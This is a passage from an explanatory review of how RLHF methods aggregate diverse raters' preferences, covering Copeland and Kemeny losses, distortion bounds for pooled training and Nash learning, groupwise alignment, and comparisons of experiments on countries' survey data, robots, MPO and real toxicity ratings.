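where τ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 1 if the rewards contradict the vote and close to 0 if they agree with it, so adding it up over all votes roughly counts the contradictions. The usual logistic loss instead keeps growing with the size of the error, from 1.3 at Δ = −1 to 6.0 at Δ = −6. That growth lets a minority's lopsided votes pull the rewards towards Borda's compromise.

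The Copeland loss is

−tanh(b · (σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2) · Δ²

The first term levels off at −1 for agreement and +1 for contradiction when b is large, and the second stops the rewards from growing without limit. An and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss ranks any single pair of responses as the majority does. The logistic loss does that too, as they acknowledge, but with several responses it produces the Borda ranking.

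The match with Copeland is doubtful for the same reason. When b is large and λ is small, the sum of the first term is again a count of contradicted votes, which is Kemeny's criterion. When λ is large, the gaps between rewards stay small and the best fit ranks responses by Borda score, so Y would come first in the running example. Copeland and Kemeny both pick a Condorcet winner if one exists, so the difference between them matters only when majorities form a cycle.

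These results also describe the best possible fit, which training may not find. Both losses are nearly flat where the reward model is confidently wrong, so training gets little signal to correct such errors.

### What votes hide

All these rules ignore, wholly or partly, how strongly raters feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost by distortion, a concept from voting theory. It is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

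(highest average reward any policy could achieve) / (average reward of the policy the rule chooses)

A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the highest possible average, and a distortion of 5 means the rule can end up with a fifth of that average. The table shows this ratio only for the running example, where the highest possible average is 6.4.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Average | Ratio |
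|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, Copeland or Kemeny | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| Population-proportional | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 1.17 |
| Pooled training | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 1.45 |

Gölz and colleagues put every rater's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A rater prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))), where u is the rater's reward and η measures how strongly choices depend on rewards. (This η is unrelated to a group's share of the raters.) Dividing the running example's rewards by 10 and setting η to 10 leaves all its choice probabilities unchanged.

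The loss comes from the shape of the logistic function, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At η = 10, a rater picks a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time, 23 points above an even split. If the response is worth 1 instead, the rater picks it nearly 100% of the time, about 50 points above. The second preference is ten times as strong but moves the vote only 2.2 times as much.

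Now suppose that 31.6% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 68.4% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so every pair of responses splits the vote 50 to 50. The special response has an average reward of 0.316, about 4.6 times the 0.068 of every other response. But the votes don't show which response is special, so when there are many responses, any rule based on the votes will probably choose one of the others.

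Making the majority's preference even weaker brings the ratio close to the general lower bound. If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning attains this bound exactly. For pooled training without a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about η for large η, and at most the square of the bound above.

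| η | How often a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0.5 | Distortion of Nash learning (best possible) | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 92% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. No rival beats the trained policy on average, so the trained policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues then bound the logistic function by straight lines, which converts this bound on win rates into a bound on average rewards but loses a factor of about η/2. For pooled training, they compare both the Borda winner and the best response with a random alternative, so they have to take this step twice and the factor is squared.

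Distortion gets worse as raters choose more reliably, because mistakes show how little a rater cares about the difference between two responses. If raters never made mistakes, even the best randomised rule could fall short by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of responses. That guarantee would be worthless for a language model, which can produce an almost unlimited number of responses. With noisy choices, the bounds don't depend on the number of responses.

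The lower bound also assumes that the developer has one comparison per rater. With several comparisons per rater, a rule could detect the pattern in the example above, where some raters always pick the special response and the rest hardly care. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for rules that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response, including Borda and maximal lotteries. To do better, a method would have to use how each rater's answers relate to one another.

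The rules don't require comparing rewards between people, but calculating distortion does, because it averages everyone's rewards on a common scale with a common zero. It also assumes that all raters' choices are equally sensitive to differences in reward. If we add 3 to all of group B's rewards in the running example, nobody votes differently, but the ratio for pooled training falls from 1.45 to 1.36. Because distortion is based on the average reward, Nash learning gets a perfect ratio in the example even though it gives group B its worst response.

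### The case for pooling

The KL penalty can make pooled training look far worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with η. A version of their example with η = 10 has three responses:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 99.95% of raters | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for 0.05% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often (0.055% of the time against 0.037%) because a few raters strongly prefer it. If almost all the comparisons involve c, the pooled reward model ranks b above a. This does no harm if the policy can choose c, but it does if the policy has to stay close to a reference model that splits its responses between a and b and almost never produces c. The policy then moves to b and gets an average reward of 0.0005, and a would have given 200 times as much.

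Nash learning avoids this because the same limit on distance from the reference model applies to the policy and its rival policies. One permitted rival always gives a, and most raters prefer a to b. Nash learning's guarantee therefore holds for any reference model and any limit on how far the policy can move.

The example needs an extreme mismatch. For b to overtake a, c has to appear in the comparison data about 2,700 times as often as either of them, although the reference model hardly ever produces it. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argued that this mismatch causes the exponential loss, and that pooled training itself doesn't. They study a version with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before training the policy. In a representative range of KL penalties, its distortion grows in proportion to

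η · B

leaving out smaller factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference model. Because of the logarithm, a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of about 7 and a millionfold mismatch about 14.

When the comparisons come from the reference model itself, the distortion is of order η. No rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor, so pooled training would be nearly as good as Nash learning by this measure. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users have diverse preferences.

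This is a good defence of pooling for a developer who wants a high average. It is also a reason to collect comparisons of the model's own responses, since a public dataset of other models' responses brings the mismatch back. The defence doesn't extend to minorities, because one group can lose a lot even when the average changes only by a constant factor.

Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion from pooling has no limit, even for a fixed η, when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its top model could in theory be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

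### Different responses for different groups

Every rule so far gives all users the same policy. If the developer knows something about each user, the policy can depend on that information. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee for Nash learning from the whole population to every group on a list.

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. But a user may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, and can receive only one response. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten traits would take up to 1,024 policies, most of them with very little data.

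Groupwise learning instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It learns from one user at a time:

1. Mix the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to, according to their weights.
2. Show the user two responses, one drawn from this mixture and one drawn at random from the rest, and record the choice.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards responses that do well against the mixture, and raise the group's weight if its own lottery does well against it.

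The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough data, no fixed lottery beats it by much in any listed group, so each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, is at most about η/2. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group and increases only slightly with the number of groups, which enters through a logarithm.

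The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the running example, giving each group its own favourite would raise the average across raters to 8, which no single policy can achieve. If group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the method can't improve on the general bound.

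Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They treated the ratings as true rewards and simulated one comparison per person, in which the person always chose the coffee they had rated higher. A second test used answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 playing different personas. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, measured on people left out of training and averaged over many runs.

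| Policy | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On coffee, the worst-served group got 93% of its best achievable reward under groupwise learning and 78% under Nash learning. The 95% interval for the difference in distortion is 0.15 to 0.25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain comes from knowing the groups, because the same algorithm did almost as badly as Nash learning when it had to serve everyone the same way.

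The untrained policy, which picks a coffee at random, served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised the average across all raters but left several groups worse off than with no training. Groupwise learning improved on random choice only from 1.12 to 1.08, and one version of it did slightly worse than random choice when simulated raters chose very noisily. On the sky question, random choice was a poor option because two of the six answers were false.

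The choice of coffee groups made the test favourable. The researchers chose them by judgment after looking at a separate tenth of the data, and included some because their tastes differed from the average. Less informative groups would probably gain less.

The method also requires the developer to know which groups a user belongs to, both during training and whenever the model answers. A company might get this from account settings or saved conversations. Users who don't log in, or who would rather not reveal their age or religion, can't benefit in the same way. A group left off the list has no guarantee of its own. Some answers, such as a public notice or a summary for a whole committee, have to be the same for everyone, so the developer still needs a rule for choosing between X and Y.

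## How do the rules compare when tested side by side?

Most experiments so far compare one new method with pooled training. Only a few studies have tested several rules on the same data, and their results differ on which works best. In one, a rule meant to protect the worst-off group served that group slightly worse than a plain average did.

### Four ways to combine countries' scores

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained the small model Gemma-2B on Pew Research Center opinion surveys and treated each country as a group. One survey question asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount. The model gave a single answer meant to fit every country, either a probability for each option or a ranking of them. A separate small model for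 each country, trained to predict that country's survey results, then scored the answer. The design was federated, so each country's data stayed where it was and only the scores went to a central server.

For each question, the server used the lowest score, the highest, the average, or an adaptive combination. The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries with lower past scores. If two countries' past scores are 0.5 and 0.4, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. When the countries' current scores are similar, the rule uses the plain average.

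The table shows results for the ranking task, using a reward that gives points for each option in the right position. The fairness index is 1 when all countries score the same and falls as their scores spread out.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average across countries | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
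| Lowest score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and the best fairness index, but the worst-off country scored highest under plain averaging. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but in the paper's table that figure is the rule's average across countries. The differences in the last column are small, and Srewa and colleagues give no margins of error.

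The lowest-score rule probably did badly because it works on one question at a time. If the model's ranking doesn't match one country's ranking in any position, the reward is 0, however well it fits the other countries' rankings. Many different rankings then get the same reward, so the model learns little from them. MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average over many prompts, so this result doesn't show that it would fail in the same way.

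The order of the rules also changed with the reward. Srewa and colleagues also used Kendall's tau as the reward, which measures how many pairs of options two rankings put in the same order. With this reward, the worst-off country scored 0.47 under the adaptive rule, 0.43 under the lowest-score rule and 0.40 under the average.

On the probability task, the rules hardly differed. One version used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Under three of the rules, the average distance was 0.05 and the worst-off country's was 0.06. The highest-score rule gave 0.03 and 0.07, so it improved the average but was slightly worse for the worst-off country. The adaptive rule and the plain average gave identical results on most measures, presumably because the countries' scores were so close that the adaptive rule had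 nearly always switched to the average.

The fairness index can also be misleading, because it can fall when every country is better off. If every country scores 0.3, the index is a perfect 1. If one country scores 0.5 and another 0.7, it is 0.97.

### One policy, a few, or one for each user

A developer can also avoid some of the conflict by training more than one policy. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, studied how many are worth having, given the practical limits. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, and no manufacturer could repeat that for every customer's personal policy.

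The researchers simulated 30 users of walking robots in four environments. Each user put different weights on three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, and labelled short clips of movement as good or bad. They trained one pooled policy, a separate policy for each user, and policies for two, three or five groups of users.

Their method for forming groups, PREC, works much like the clustering algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues but adds two safeguards against scarce data. All groups share a description of the robot's movements, which the system learns from clips without labels. Each group's reward model also gives a weight of 5% to users outside the group, so it doesn't depend entirely on a few people.

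Kim and colleagues scored every policy by the users' true preferences, using the average, the geometric mean (Nash welfare), and the average for the worst-off 30% of users (nine people). Each user gave 50 or 100 labels, depending on the environment. When the labels contained no errors, using three or five groups did better than both the pooled policy and individual policies on all three measures in every environment. This mostly held after they altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

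In one environment, Walker2d, the safeguards raised the score of the worst-off 30% from 0.19 to 0.48, while the average rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. One figure from the same test must be wrong, though, because the reported geometric mean for the Ant robot without the safeguards (0.421) is higher than the average (0.413), and a geometric mean can't exceed the average of the same numbers.

In another environment, Hopper, Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50 labels, the group policies were well ahead overall, but the pooled policy was best or nearly best for the worst-off users. The pooled policy's score for those users fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. Individual policies improved steadily, and at 500 labels they had the highest average welfare and Nash welfare.

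This is partly due to the trade-off between bias and variance. When each rater gives 10 labels, a personal reward model learns from only those 10, while the pooled model learns from 300.

The reason more data makes pooling worse for the worst-off users is less clear. Kim and colleagues attribute this to increasingly diverse and conflicting labels, but the same 30 users disagree about the same share of clips however many they label. Perhaps a pooled model with little data learns only what nearly everyone likes, such as a robot that stays upright, and learns the majority's more specific preferences as data increases. This would be worth testing, since the result comes from one environment and three sets of simulated users.

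None of these policies was trained to maximize the maximin objective or Nash welfare. The experiment therefore helps a developer decide how finely to divide users, but not which rule to apply when everyone has to share a policy.

### Combining policies after training

Maximin training usually means a long reinforcement learning run with several reward models. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, propose a cheaper route called mixing preference optimisation. The developer first trains a separate policy for each objective, for instance with DPO, and then multiplies their probabilities:

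π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^λ₁ · π₂(y|x)^λ₂ · … · π_K(y|x)^λ_K

The weights λ are never negative and add up to one. If the developer fixes them in advance, the result is the policy that training on the weighted sum of rewards would ideally produce. Otherwise, an algorithm uses responses sampled from the reference model to search for weights that protect the worst-off objective.

To compare objectives, Wang and colleagues first shift each reward:

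shifted reward = rₖ(x, y) − β · log E_{y∼π₀}[e^(rₖ(x, y)/β)]

MPO's stated goal is max-min, but this shift turns it into min-max regret. The shift subtracts the best KL-penalised score that objective k could get from a policy of its own. An objective's shifted score is therefore minus its regret, so raising the lowest score means reducing the largest regret. In the running example, with β = 1 and an even reference model, MPO would give X 60% of the time, Y 39% and Z 1%. The maximin policy with the same β gives X only 10% of the time.

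Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the three separate models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against those of the original model. The table gives the lowest of the three win rates and their average.

| Policy | Lowest, β = 0.1 | Average, β = 0.1 | Lowest, β = 0.5 | Average, β = 0.5 |
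|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 51.2% | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 53.5% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 50.7% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| Trained for helpfulness only | 39.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 50.8% |

MPO had the highest minimum at both settings of β. Its lead was clear at β = 0.5 but small at β = 0.1, where every combined policy was less helpful than the untrained model. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points even with 400 prompts, the number Wang and colleagues used in their smaller experiment on film reviews.

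MaxMin-RLHF did surprisingly badly. At β = 0.5, its minimum was lower than that of a policy trained for helpfulness alone. But MPO's policies learned directly from preference data, while MaxMin-RLHF relied on three ready-made reward models, two of them based on GPT-2. Each method also set its own zero point for the rewards. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference between their results comes from the rule.

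Wang and colleagues compare MPO with weighted reward sums only in theory, because they didn't train a policy on a weighted sum. They also claim that MPO needs much less computation, but they don't report training times. The claim is plausible, since MPO needs no reinforcement learning run. However, the developer has to keep several models in memory to use the combined policy, so some of the computing burden moves from training to everyday use.

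### Tests with real raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison based on real people's judgements of chatbot answers. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five-point scales, including one for toxicity. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the toxicity ratings.

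| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the differences could also come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 of them, while only about 260 answers had unanimous ratings. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is stronger evidence, because both leave at most one label per answer and averaging still did much better. But majority voting may have had fewer answers to learn from, since three people who give three different ratings have an average but no majority.

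GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity by one standard for everyone, although groups applied different standards, so the experiment doesn't show how well any group fared. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large, so in this experiment, how the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whether the ratings came from men or women.

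People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within each gender, political and ethnic group in the study. A reward model for "women" or "conservatives" would still have to combine ratings from people with different views.

Researchers have had few datasets with rater identities on which to test the rules. Halpern and colleagues fitted their ensembles to real votes without rater identities, so they could check only the shares of votes. PRISM does record identities, and *PEBS* (2026), a study that adjusts reward scores for each rater, used 26,876 PRISM comparisons from 1,391 people in 75 countries, or about 19 per person. Its pooled reward model correctly predicted 64% of the choices of people it hadn't seen. A model with a fourteenth as many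 parameters did only about three percentage points worse, so a larger model seems unlikely to remove much of the remaining error.

Newer data would support better tests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. At least 10 people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers also generated deliberately varied answers, because a model's usual answers are often too similar to reveal what people disagree about.

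Two literature searches found no study that trained a maximin policy on real chatbot raters with recorded identities. The side-by-side tests also provide little evidence about commercial practice. Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI pooled its contractors' rankings in 2022, but the company's methods may have changed a lot in the four years since.

### Who supplied the preferences, and who judged the results

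The table brings together the main experiments on protecting or representing groups, including several from earlier sections.

| Study | Source of preferences | Groups | Basis for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4 playing raters | 2 | GPT-4's judgement |
| *SharedRep-RLHF* | Reward formulas | 2 | The same formulas |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Simulated raters | 4 countries in one test | Rewards implied by the policies |
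| Kim and colleagues (robots) | 30 scripted users | 2, 3 or 5 | The users' formulas |
| Wang and colleagues (MPO) | Public preference data | 3 objectives | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's judgement |
| Ramesh and colleagues | National survey answers | 5 countries | Other survey answers |
| Srewa and colleagues | National survey answers | Many countries | The training rewards |
| Brodkey and colleagues | Coffee ratings | 6, overlapping | Ratings by other people |
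| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 raters | Gender, politics, ethnicity | GPT-4o-mini's judgement |

Four of the nine used only simulated preferences, and two of those had just two groups, each with a fixed taste. Such tests can show that an algorithm works as intended, but they are poor evidence of how much it would help real groups, whose members disagree with each other and share some tastes with members of other groups.

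The language models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may predict each group's tastes more accurately, which would help every method that relies on group reward models, but the groups would still disagree.

Some comparisons gave the new method better data than its rival. MaxMin-RLHF's largest gains, for example, came against a pooled model trained on unbalanced data. Srewa and colleagues avoided this problem because their average counts every country equally. Kim and colleagues also avoided it because their users all gave the same number of labels within each environment. These fairer comparisons were also the ones where a plain average or a pooled policy sometimes did best for the worst-off.

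Many studies also score a method by the quantity it was trained to improve, or by the same model that supplied the preferences. This is a reasonable first check on an algorithm, but if a reward model misjudges what a group wants, the mistake affects both training and evaluation, and the policy looks better than it is. Brodkey and colleagues' coffee experiment came closest to avoiding this problem, but it did not involve training a chatbot.

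None of these studies had a group's own members judge the answers of a language model trained on that group's behalf. Such a test needn't be expensive. With 400 judgements from each group, researchers could tell a 55% win rate from an even split. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 in total, or $1.10 for each answer rated. At that price, 400 judgements from each of five groups would cost about $2,200.
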